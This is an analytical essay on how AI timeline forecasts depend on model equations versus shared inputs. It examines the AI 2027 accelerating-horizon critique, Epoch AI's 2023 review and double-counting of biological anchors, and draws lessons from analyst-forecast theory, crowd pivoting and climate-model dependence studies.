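However large n gets, this can't exceed 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. Lifland's target needed about 16 doublings, which take 37 months on this curve and 73 months on a plain exponential. If AI could currently manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the horizon would have to double another 36 times. The curve would fit all of those doublings into about eight extra months, while a plain exponential would need more than 13 extra years.

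In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, points out that this curve gives a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 from any starting horizon. Titotal credits a Reddit user with running the full simulation with a 15-nanosecond starting horizon. In that run, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Another critic argued to the forecasters that the model hardly responded to current AI capabilities and that its accelerating terms predetermined the answer.

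Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 are very different results. He thought it reasonable for the most likely dates to stay close together, because he expected growth in computation and algorithms to slow around 2029. After more discussion, he accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. He explained that the forecasters would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely from such a start, so they had in effect tied that part of the model to the current horizon. He still defended a substantial chance that the trend would accelerate towards infinity, and he doubted that a more rigorous model would have led to a very different view of 2027.

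That is a fair defence against the nanosecond test, which applies the model to a world its settings were never meant to describe, but it works less well for ordinary errors. If METR's estimate of the current horizon were half the true value, correcting it would shorten the forecast wait by 4.5 months on a plain exponential, but by less than one month on the accelerating curve with Lifland's target. So on the accelerating curve, the horizon estimate could be badly wrong with little effect on the date. An error in METR's doubling time, T, would have its full effect because the whole wait is proportional to T. Changing T from 4.5 to 7 months raises the upper limit on the wait from 45 months to 70.

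titotal also fitted two curves to METR's past horizons. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. Past measurements couldn't decide between them, so whoever picked the curve largely picked the forecast. The original write-up gave several arguments for acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove one of them, about the shrinking delay between training and release, after titotal showed that it pointed the wrong way if it worked at all. A later version of the model also made the 10% figure uncertain.

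The move from the *AI 2027* model to the December model gives an idea of how much the equations can matter when the main data source stays the same. With Lifland's median parameters and accelerating growth, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five years roughly as follows:

- new parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend, added one year
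- slower projected growth in computation and staff added one year
- a smaller effect from AI research assistance before the milestone added two years
- treating computation for experiments as a separate input added one year

The first two changes are to inputs and the others are mainly to the equations, so the equations account for about three of the five years. Part of the difference over research assistance came from a bug in the old model. The old model also assumed, without its developers noticing, that software doesn't get harder to improve. Both models used METR's measurements, but this did not prevent these errors.

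### Running every model with every set of inputs

These comparisons don't show whether two models agree because of their equations, their inputs, or a chance combination of both. Kwa changed equations and inputs together. The August test varied the evidence inside one model, and the list above compares two versions from one team. Crox's re-run of Davidson's model comes closest to separating these causes, but it changed only two inputs in one model.

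Ryan Greenblatt spent about three hours reviewing *GATE* for Epoch AI. In *Comments from Ryan*, he reports that the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median, and that he couldn't tell which parameters differed from earlier modelling. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that he disagreed with the model's structure and couldn't compensate by adjusting its parameters.

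A crossed design would settle this sort of question. The analyst would run every model with every team's inputs, including the combinations that nobody has published, and arrange the dates in a grid. Each date can then be written as

date = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the inputs + remainder

A model's effect is the difference between its average date across all the input sets and the overall average. An input set's effect is calculated the same way, using its average date across all the models. The remainder is specific to a particular pairing of model and input set, for example because one model is unusually sensitive to the growth rate of computation.

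Here is an invented example, with three imaginary models and three imaginary sets of inputs:

| | Inputs P | Inputs Q | Inputs R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 | 2034 |
| Model B | 2032 | 2036 | 2043 | 2037 |
| Model C | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Average | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 | 2034 |

To split the variation, the analyst squares each effect and adds the squares over all nine cells. The input effects are −4, 0 and +4 years, and each applies to three cells, so their squares add up to 3 × (16 + 0 + 16) = 96. The model effects are 0, +3 and −3 years, and their squares add up to 3 × (0 + 9 + 9) = 54. The squared differences between the nine dates and 2034 add up to 162, which leaves 12 for particular pairings of inputs and equations. Inputs therefore account for 59% of the variation, the models' equations for 33%, and the pairings for 7%.

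Suppose model A had been published with inputs Q, model B with P, and model C with R. Readers would see 2034, 2032 and 2033, and might think that three separate efforts had converged. Across all pairings of models and inputs, however, the dates range from 2028 to 2043. The published dates would be close only because the slowest model happened to be paired with the fastest inputs, and the fastest model with the slowest inputs.

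If all three teams had copied inputs P, they would have published dates of 2030, 2032 and 2028, which also look like fair agreement. But if R turned out to be the accurate set, these dates would be too early by eight, eleven and five years, even if each model's equations were sound. A reader who sees only the published dates can't tell this case from the previous one or from real confirmation.

Much of the software for a real version already exists. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a public playground where users can enter their own parameters for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. According to Epoch AI, the Direct Approach lets users change investment, hardware, algorithmic progress and the training requirement. *GATE* and the AI Futures Model also have interactive sites. The August update might be the easiest place to start, because it already has three forecasters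 and three ways of setting the requirement. Publishing all nine dates as they stood before anyone's final adjustments would show whether the close agreement found with Kokotajlo's parameters also appears with Lifland's and Halstead's.

Crossing models and inputs from different teams would be harder. Biological anchors doesn't use a time horizon as an input, and the Direct Approach doesn't represent AI speeding up research. The analyst would have to translate inputs where possible, leave some cells empty, and use the same milestone for every model. The percentages would also depend on which models and input sets were included. Adding an input set whose training requirement is met very late would raise the share due to inputs, even if nobody found that set plausible.

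If every team took its estimate of algorithmic progress from the same study, that number would be identical in every column, and the grid wouldn't show how much the dates depend on it. The analyst could add columns that change one shared figure at a time, across its whole published range. For algorithmic progress, that could mean running each model at 1.3x, 3x and 10x a year. The grid would then show how far an error in that figure could move all the dates together, though finding out whether the figure is wrong would still take new measurements.

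## Shared sources in expert judgement and in reviews of forecasts

Many forecasts of advanced AI come from people who give a date without using a quantitative model. An analyst can change a model's inputs and see how far its date moves, but can't do the same with a person who has read and discussed Cotra's report. If a review averages such people's dates with those from the models they have read, it counts some published estimates more than once.

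### Epoch AI's 2023 review

In January 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive. Five came from models: biological anchors, the three base-rate models with medians after 2100, and a model of when computers could emulate a whole human brain. The other five were judgements. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, gave dates from eight people. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had predictions from 314 people, and the research group AI Impacts had surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers, 17% of those it contacted. The last two were Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts.

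Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast. They estimated how likely a model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate or, for a judgement, how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI scaled the ratings to add up to one within each group and averaged them across the staff.

| Forecast | Group | Median | Average weight in its group |
|---|---|---|---|
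| Biological anchors | Model | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors (failed trials) | Model | After 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions (economic doublings) | Model | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights (count of discoveries) | Model | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Model | 2064 | 3% |
| Samotsvety | Judgement | 2043 | 40% |
| Metaculus | Judgement | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's own forecast | Judgement | 2040 | 17% |
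| Karnofsky's own forecast | Judgement | 2060 | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgement | 2059 | 8% |

The staff disagreed a good deal about the models, and their individual weights for biological anchors ran from 14% to 83%.

Epoch AI took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, reasoning that each model starts from different assumptions and that its weight represents the chance that those assumptions hold. For the judgements, it averaged the logarithms of the odds, a common way to pool forecasts from experts who have already taken everything they know into account. The combined median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements.

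Biological anchors had a 50% weight but contributed roughly four fifths of the models' combined probability of transformative AI by 2050. It gave a 47% probability, while the next two most trusted models gave 11% and 8%. Multiplying each model's probability by its weight and adding the results gives about 29%, of which biological anchors contributes 23.5 percentage points.

In its review, Epoch AI kept models and judgements apart because it thought they played different roles. A model gives someone a starting probability, and a judgement is what a person believes after considering the models and everything else. The review acknowledges that the judgements may use the models as inputs, and it never merges the two groups into one date. In a comment on Sevilla's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), the EA Forum post that announced the review, Vasco Grilo noted that the two groups' medians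 were 44 years apart, with a midpoint of 2067, and asked how much weight each group should get. Anyone who adopts that midpoint counts biological anchors twice, once as a model and again through the judgements of people who used it.

### The echo chamber objection

One reader thought the review should also have accounted for how much the forecasts influenced one another. The reader wrote that Metaculus and Samotsvety already incorporated biological anchors, and that Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other heavily in conversation. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" in most of the forecasts and therefore gave much more weight to base-rate models such as semi-informative priors.

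The evidence that these forecasts draw on published models is good for some and weak for others. Cotra's personal forecast comes from the biological anchors model with updated inputs. Karnofsky drew on nine in-depth pieces, but *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that only three seem to give numerical dates: a survey of AI experts, biological anchors and semi-informative priors. The last two are also in Epoch AI's list of models. Epoch AI reports that a large factor in Samotsvety's move to earlier dates seems to have been a shift from outside-view models to inside-view ones, the category that includes biological anchors. The link for Metaculus rests only on the reasonable guess that some of 314 people interested in AI forecasting had read the best-known report on it. If all four links are real, forecasts with 92% of the weight in the judgement group were influenced by models,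 mostly by biological anchors.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have replied to this reader, although it answered another who had found a mistake in its treatment of Karnofsky's figures. Lizka, an EA Forum user who highlighted the post there, also wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and Sevilla thanked her for "really good feedback". The averaging doesn't correct for shared sources. The weights come from staff ratings of trustworthiness, so two forecasts that share a source can each get full weight. Staff who trusted biological anchors also tended to trust Cotra's own forecast, so the overlap may even have raised the weights.

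Still, the most easily documented overlap had little effect on the result. Removing Cotra and Karnofsky from the judgement group and rescaling the other weights raises the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from 57% to about 59%. The judgement medians also range from 2039 to 2060, so these forecasters weren't just repeating Cotra's 2052. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the forecasters had rejected the models or had accepted the reasoning but used different numbers.

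The reader's complaint is easier to defend than the proposed remedy, which was to move half of the weight on biological anchors to semi-informative priors. That change would lower the models' combined probability for 2050 by nine percentage points. The biological anchors forecast already looks too late, given how fast effective compute has grown, so the change would probably have made the combined forecast worse.

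### One model counted three times

Suppose a review averages four dates with equal weights. One comes from a model, one each from forecasters A and B, and one from a survey whose respondents have never heard of the model. Forecaster A takes 60% of their date from the model, forecaster B takes 40%, and each bases the rest on their own thinking.

The model says 2050. Left to themselves, A would say 2035 and B would say 2030, but after deferring they report 2044 and 2038. The survey says 2040, and the average of the four is 2043. The model's true weight in that average is its direct weight plus whatever comes through the forecasters:

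true weight = 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.6) + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.50

The model therefore has half the weight in the average, although the review lists it at a quarter. A's own thinking gets 10%, B's gets 15% and the survey gets 25%. If correcting a mistake in the model moves its date ten years earlier, the average moves five years earlier once A and B have updated, twice as far as the listed weight implies. If the four underlying views are equally error-prone and independent, the average is worth about 2.9 independent forecasts instead of four.

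If the reviewer left the model out of the review, A, B and the survey would each have a third of the weight, and the model would still have a third of the total through A and B. To reduce the model's total weight to a quarter while treating the other three equally, the reviewer would have to give the model a direct weight of −12.5% and each of the others 37.5%. The negative weight subtracts part of what the model has already contributed through A and B.

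The same arithmetic applies to averages of log odds, so it applies to Epoch AI's judgement group. If the forecasters with 92% of the weight had each taken a third of their log odds from biological anchors, that model would have accounted for about 31% of the group's average, even though it isn't on the group's list. Nobody has measured the actual shares.

Including one source several times in a weighted average pulls the average towards that source but doesn't make the result more certain. Overconfidence is more likely to arise when readers look at the separate dates, because the published views in the example span 12 years, while the underlying views span 20, from 2030 to 2050.

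### Whom forecasters say they defer to

To use this formula, a reviewer needs to know how much each forecaster defers and to whom. In October 2022, Sam Clarke's post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* proposed that people disclose this. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who quoted timelines had formed their own view, and that listeners treated every quoted date as an independent impression when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make people too sure of their dates, and groups whose members mostly talked to one another could converge for no good reason.

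Clarke's remedy was to replace a bare "median 2040" with a sentence about where the number came from. One sample answer is from someone who thought for half an hour, put their own numbers into the biological anchors model, got 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept all the report's assumptions. Another is from someone who defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most.

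The post also advertised a survey, which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. They named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and biological anchors into one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments.

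The survey is weak evidence about the field, because anyone could respond and it had no question about how much weight people gave to each name. It may well understate deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less frequently named people themselves defer to the popular ones, and that some respondents named themselves because having one's own view "is cool". A commenter on Clarke's post had already argued that people who hear technical reasons for a date often think the reasons persuaded them when they are deferring to the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this "loads". If that is common, asking forecasters to name their sources will reveal only part of the overlap.

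Some forecasters try to separate their own views from those they reach by deferring to others. One forecaster, in the EA Forum discussion of *Broad timelines*, usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, "to avoid deference cascades". Their distribution after deferring is a bit wider and has a later median. They found the two views hard to separate, though, because even the non-deferring view comes from talking to many people.

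### Why an average overweights what everyone knows

Accountants and economists have studied a similar problem in forecasts of company earnings and economic growth, which can be checked within months. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved that the average of analysts' earnings forecasts gives too much weight to information the analysts share, even if every analyst is perfectly rational.

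Suppose five analysts each have the same public report and one private piece of evidence, and all six pieces are equally reliable. Each analyst sensibly gives the report half the weight, so the average of their forecasts also gives it half, and each private piece gets 10%. Someone who could see all six pieces would give each a sixth. The report therefore has three times the weight it should have, and the average's standard error is about a third larger than necessary. With 20 analysts, the report still has half the weight, when it should have about 5%.

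Kim and colleagues derived a correction that adds a positive multiple of the average's latest change to the current average. Roughly, the earlier average represents what everyone already knew, so the change shows which way the new private evidence points, and the average moves too little in that direction. For AI timelines, this correction could easily backfire. In November 2026, one forecasting team moved its dates sharply earlier, mainly because of a single public report by METR. Adding a multiple of that change would have overweighted the report still further.

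Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, measure the overlap as the share of analysts' uncertainty that is common to all of them. They calculate it from the number of forecasts, the spread among them and the error of their average. In the example with one report and five private pieces, that share is half. Nobody can calculate the error until the outcome is known, so the method can't be used on AI timelines yet.

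Corrections of this kind have had modest effects on real economic forecasts. In *Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation*, Crowe (2010) studied growth forecasts for many countries and found the predicted bias towards older public information. A simple adjustment reduced errors by 5%. The forecasters seemed unaware of the bias in their average forecast, though they weren't individually irrational.

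Other studies, by contrast, find that individuals give shared information too little weight. Jiang and Chen, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average give too much weight to their private information, and Reslow (2019), in *Inefficient Use of Competitors’ Forecasts?*, found that economic forecasters make too little use of competitors' forecasts. These results are compatible with the theorem, which concerns the average forecast. An analyst who ignores some public evidence makes a worse forecast but may improve the group's average. In the five-analyst example, the average would be most accurate if each analyst gave the report only a sixth of the weight, though every individual forecast would be less accurate.

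Experimental evidence supports collecting people's views before they defer to others. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports an experiment on Estimize, a website that gathers earnings forecasts from the public, which restricted what randomly selected users could see. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and because of the results Estimize made its platform "blind" from November 2015.

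### Correcting a crowd without knowing the answer

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, found a correction that needs neither a track record nor the true answer. They ask each person for two numbers, their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's. If A is the average estimate and G is the average guess about others, then

corrected estimate = A + k × (A − G)

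They call this pivoting, and the simplest version sets k to 1. In their first study, people saw sample flips of biased coins and estimated how many of 100 flips would be heads. Everyone saw the same set of flips, and some or all participants also saw extra flips.

Suppose a coin gives 60 heads in 100, but the shared flips suggest 50. If everyone also has a private sample and trusts it as much as the shared one, the average estimate A is 55. People can't see one another's private samples, so they expect others' estimates to fall between the shared figure and their own, which makes G about 52.5. Pivoting moves A further from the shared figure by k times the 2.5-point gap between A and G. With k = 1 the result is 57.5, and with k = 2 it is 60, the right answer. The ideal k is 1 divided by the weight the crowd as a whole gives to private information. That weight is one half in this example, but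 the organiser usually doesn't know it.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes always using k = 2. In a large crowd that fits the model's assumptions, k = 2 is the largest correction whose expected squared error never exceeds the simple average's. Rilling compared the methods on existing data, including Palley and Soll's coin data and guesses of grocery prices from pictures. The table gives the root mean squared error in each task's units.

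| Task | Simple average | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, only some have a private sample | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, the better informed share one extra sample | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |

With k = 1, the error fell by 29% in the most favourable coin task, but by only 5% to 7% for groceries and calories. k = 2 beat the simple average in all twelve of Rilling's datasets, which also include basketball results and trivia questions, though in two the difference could have been due to chance. The best value of k, which nobody could have known beforehand, was above 5 in half of the datasets.

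Pivoting works less well when the same bias affects people's estimates and their guesses about others' estimates. Palley and Soll noticed that both leaned towards 50 heads, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting with k = 1 therefore helped least with the most lopsided coins. Many AI forecasters seem to discount fast trends, which could have the same effect. Someone who discounts a trend probably expects others to discount it too, so the gap between A and G would reflect little of the error.

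None of Rilling's datasets concerns AI, and nobody seems to have applied pivoting or the analysts' correction to AI timelines. Clarke's survey could have allowed pivoting by also asking respondents for their own median and the median they expected from others. A much smaller crowd would be an obstacle, because k = 2 does poorly with around five people, and Epoch AI had only about that many forecasts in each group.

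A bigger obstacle is that forecasters already know one another's dates. Pivoting depends on people guessing the average from their own information. If Metaculus displays the average, everyone can copy it, so G equals A and the correction is zero, however large the shared error. An organiser would have to collect each person's forecast and guess of the average before showing anyone the results, as Estimize did with its forecasts. Even then, well-read forecasters could largely predict the others' answers. Asking them how far they relied on biological anchors or on METR would probably reveal more.

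## How climate science and climate economics measured the same problem

Climate scientists also average models that have a lot in common, but they can compare those models with decades of observations. A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects results from research centres around the world and generally accepts any that want to take part, so nobody has chosen the models to be independent. The centres share literature, ideas, test data and even sections of code, according to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019).

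### Family trees from model output

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their output was. They used control simulations, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant, and compared how temperature or rainfall varied across the globe and over time in each model. They then used hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the two most similar models, then the next most similar, and so on until every model is included. Models from the same institution came out close together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Because the method uses only output, it can detect relationships that nobody has documented.

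A follow-up on the next generation of models, also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. Agreement between a new generation and the old one is therefore only weak evidence that the old one was right.

This kind of tree doesn't show how to correct an average. It can also mislead, because two models may produce similar output through different mechanisms, and two that share a component may differ because their builders adjusted it differently. Counting shared components directly avoids mistaking similar output for a shared mechanism. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Julien Boé, who counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that each pair of models shared. Even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. Boé had to rely on version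 numbers to judge which components were identical, although modelling centres probably don't number their versions consistently.

### Counting the effective number of climate models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models an ensemble of 24 was equivalent to. They compared each model's average climate for 1979–1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover, winds and sea temperature. They subtracted the observed value from the simulated one at every point on a global grid, then divided by the observed variability to make errors in different quantities comparable. This produced a map of errors for each model and quantity.

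The maps looked alike. For winter rainfall, even the model with the least typical errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the average error map, and the most typical had 0.81. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from each map and then measured what similarity remained. One of their two methods uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between models. For M models, it is equivalent to

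effective number = M² / (sum of all the squared correlations in the table)

The table includes each model's correlation of 1 with itself. If the models are otherwise uncorrelated, the sum and the effective number are both M. If they all have the same error map, the sum is M² and the effective number is 1.

For the northern hemisphere, this method gave 7.5 effective models out of 24. The other method, based on how widely correlations scatter when they come from few independent models, gave 9. For individual quantities, the effective number of models ranged from about 3 to 15. A 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with the 4.2% expected from an independent one.

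With the common error left in, the first method gave only three to four effective models. Even that is too high for judging how accurate the average is, because the squared correlations measure how varied the error maps are rather than how much of the error averaging removes. If every pair of the 24 models had a correlation of 0.5, the formula above would give 3.6 effective models, while the earlier formula for the error of an average would give 1.9.

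Most of the similarity in the climate models' errors was spread across models with no obvious connection. Nine pairs had clearly correlated errors after removal of the common pattern, and the models in each pair shared code or came from the same centre. But dropping six models that were closely related to others in the ensemble raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler mention similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplified treatments of small-scale processes as plausible causes of the wider similarity. In AI forecasting, likewise, the superforecasters who used neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's still expected slow growth in computation.

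However, errors can be correlated without coming from a common source. Abramowitz and colleagues discuss two proposals that independent climate models should have an error correlation of 0.5 when chance affects the outcome. Suppose two models' results and the real climate are three unrelated draws with the same variance, v. Each model's error is its value minus the real one, so each error has a variance of 2v. The real value appears in both errors, so their covariance is v, and the correlation is v/2v, or 0.5. Pennell and Reichler largely avoided this by using 20-year averages, in which much of the random variation cancels out. AI will reach each milestone only once, so forecasters can't average out the effect of chance on its date. Two forecasting models with no shared inputs could therefore miss in the same direction.

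### Weighting by family

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the ancestry of climate models through their code. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) reports that their genealogy covers 167 models, 114 of them from three phases of CMIP. They focused on the code for atmospheric physics because clouds probably contribute most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Stanley counts 12 main families, while a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) counts 14. According to the consortium, the three largest families accounted for about 70% of the models in CMIP6, the latest phase, up from 52% in CMIP5.

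Kuma and colleagues tried two ways to keep large model families from dominating the average. Family weighting gives each family the same total weight and divides it equally among the members. Ancestry weighting divides the weight at every branch of the family tree. If an old model has two descendants, B and C, and C has since split into D and E, then B gets half the family's weight and D and E get a quarter each.

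In a hypothetical example, six models from one family each have a climate sensitivity of 4 °C, and four unrelated models each have one of 3 °C. The simple average is 3.6 °C. Family weighting counts the six related models as one, which lowers the average to 3.2 °C.

Both kinds of weighting lowered the average climate sensitivity of the CMIP6 models by about 0.25 °C and hardly changed the CMIP5 average, which brought the two generations closer together. Much of the difference came from six models in the family of Britain's Hadley Centre, which had similar and unusually high sensitivities. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, were spread fairly evenly around the overall average, so reducing their weight would barely change it. The size of a family was therefore a poor guide to how much it distorted the average, because its models also had to have results that were similar to one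 another and different from the rest.

Weighting by family also doesn't account for whether a family is right, which only observations can show. Accuracy alone isn't a good criterion either. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work in which averaging the models that best matched observations, without regard to dependence, could give a worse result than averaging models picked at random.

They recommend testing any weighting scheme on data not used to set the weights. In a "model-as-truth" test, the analyst treats one model's output as the real climate, uses its simulated past to weight the other models, and checks whether their weighted average predicts its simulated future better than a plain average does. The analyst then repeats this with each model in turn. An error common to every model makes the test too easy, because the output treated as real contains the same error. A version for AI forecasting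 could treat the dates from *GATE* as the truth and see how well the other models predict them, but it would also miss any error that *GATE* shares with those models.

### Reused numbers in the economics of climate damage

Climate economists reuse numbers as well as code, so their field is a closer parallel to AI forecasting. They use damage functions to convert a rise in temperature into a loss of GDP. To build one, an economist often gathers published estimates of the loss at various temperatures and fits a curve through them, a procedure called meta-regression. Many of those estimates were updates of older ones or used them as inputs. In 2013, William Nordhaus published an influential curve based on 13 studies. Five were his own, and four came from the other two leading modellers.

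In *Methodology Matters*, Howard and Sterner (2025) update their 2017 study, which dealt with this duplication. For the 2017 study, they gathered 49 estimates, 43 of which met their standards, and traced which ones were derived from others. They counted an estimate as a duplicate if the same author had a newer one using the same method, or if it relied on an estimate already in the collection. Removing duplicates left 26 estimates from 20 studies. Their standard errors also allowed for correlated errors among estimates from the same model.

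Removing the duplicates raised the average damage in the collection from 6.3% to 9.5% of GDP. Some of these estimates were for much more warming than others, so the fitted curve is a better comparison. For warming of up to 4 °C, removing duplicates raised the main damage coefficient by 81%. Older estimates tended to be lower, and researchers had had more time to reuse them, so duplication had pulled the curve down. The standard errors also grew, because the copies had made the evidence look more precise than it was.

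The 2017 curve put damage from 3 °C of warming at 7% to 8% of GDP, excluding catastrophes, compared with 2.4% in Nordhaus's model at the time. Removing duplicates accounts for only part of that gap. New data raised the coefficient by a further 55%, and the economists also controlled for which kinds of damage each study covered. When they included the five estimates for warming above 4 °C, the effect of removing duplicates was no longer statistically significant.

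Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, reached a much lower estimate, a loss of about 2% of income at 3 °C. Tol notes in *A meta analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* that Nordhaus and Moffat too had discounted studies that republished earlier estimates. In their update, Howard and Sterner attribute their continuing disagreement with Nordhaus mainly to differences in how they searched for studies, selected and weighted them, and controlled for method. Removing duplicates corrects one fault in an average, but analysts still have to decide which of the remaining estimates to believe.

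The update has 105 estimates from 38 studies, and their range is much wider than in 2017. Estimated damage at 3 °C of warming, again excluding catastrophes, is 3.2% of GDP if warming doesn't affect economic growth and 9.2% if it does.

The upper figure depended heavily on one faulty study. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an estimate of economic damage in *Nature*. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks, used the study's damage function in scenarios for its members (NGFS 2025). The US Congressional Budget Office and the World Bank also cited the study, according to the news site Fakti. Other researchers then found that data from Uzbekistan for 1995–1999 had skewed the results. Without that country, the estimated damage in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

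Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025. They told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised", and they had already published a corrected analysis. The economists Howard and Sterner replaced the retracted study with a 2025 one by Bearpark and colleagues in *Methodology Matters* (2026), the slides presenting their update. This lowered the coefficient for effects on growth from 2.0 to 1.05. At 3 °C of warming, the estimate with growth effects fell from 9.2% of GDP to about 6.3%, while the estimate without them stayed at 3.2%.

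This is what a mistake in a widely used AI input might look like. Organizations that hadn't made the damage function used it, and they couldn't easily have spotted five bad years of data from one country. But the data were open to outsiders, and Howard and Sterner had recorded where each estimate came from, so they could replace one study and report the difference. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the field on similar grounds, arguing that openness followed by correction is how good science works. Forecasters could make the same kind of correction to METR's time horizons, but not to most of METR's estimate for Anthropic.

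### When agreement between models confirms a result

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several models or methods lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins gave the idea its best-known form in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

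William Wimsatt developed this into a general account in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He also warned that results can seem robust when the methods behind them aren't independent. His example was a series of mathematical models in biology in which natural selection between groups mostly appeared weak. The biologist Michael Wade had shown that the models shared simplifying assumptions that biased the results against group selection.

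The word "independent" needs care here. In statistics, two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Good climate models can't be independent in that sense, because they all ought to resemble the real climate. The requirement has to apply once the truth is fixed. If H is the hypothesis and A and B are two models' results in its favour, the premise is

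P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H)

and the same must hold if H is false. Each result then multiplies the odds on H by its own factor. Suppose that H is "AI will automate coding before 2030", that it starts with even odds, and that each model says yes with a probability of 80% if H is true and 40% if it is false. One yes doubles the odds and raises the probability of H to 67%. A second yes doubles them again, to 80%.

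Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), argue that people often check for the wrong kind of independence. Two lines of evidence may use different materials, assumptions or theories and still fail the probabilistic condition, in which case they can support a hypothesis less together than each does alone. With the same figures, if both models make the same mistakes when H is false, they wrongly return yes together 40% of the time. If, when H is true, each wrongly returns no 20% of the time but never on the same occasion, both return yes 60% of the time. Two yeses then favour H by only 60 to 40, and its probability is 60%, lower than after one yes. This case is extreme, but it shows that using different data and equations doesn't guarantee that agreement is good evidence.

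Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more basic objection in their 1993 critique of Levins. If one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false in some respect, and then it isn't clear why agreement should count as evidence. It may reflect something the models share instead of something about the world. Levins replied that the models are meant to share a core of well-supported assumptions while the doubtful ones vary. If the result holds as those vary, it depends on the core, which scientists can test separately.

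The reply works when someone has varied the doubtful assumptions and the core has independent support. For climate models, part of the core is well-tested physics. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that sharing the equations of fluid motion doesn't make models dependent in a harmful way, and that independence matters where observations leave room for different approaches. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement would justify more confidence in climate predictions, such as when at least one model is likely to be right about the quantity in question. She concluded that scientists couldn't generally show that the models of the time met these conditions.

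AI forecasting models have a weaker core. Their shared arithmetic is sound, and so are figures like the speed of an Nvidia chip, but the assumption that enough effective compute will automate all research has no comparable record of tests. Although Kwa's simplified model is a good example of robustness in Levins's sense, its agreement with the AI Futures Model isn't evidence for the core they share.

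### What carries over to AI forecasting

Family trees are easier to draw for AI forecasting models than for climate models because there are only a handful of AI forecasting models, and most of their builders publish the sources of their inputs. Howard and Sterner's rule for duplicates also works for AI forecasts if the analyst applies it to inputs rather than whole forecasts. The training requirements in Davidson's model and *GATE* would count as duplicates of Cotra's, but Davidson's equations for how AI speeds up research would not.

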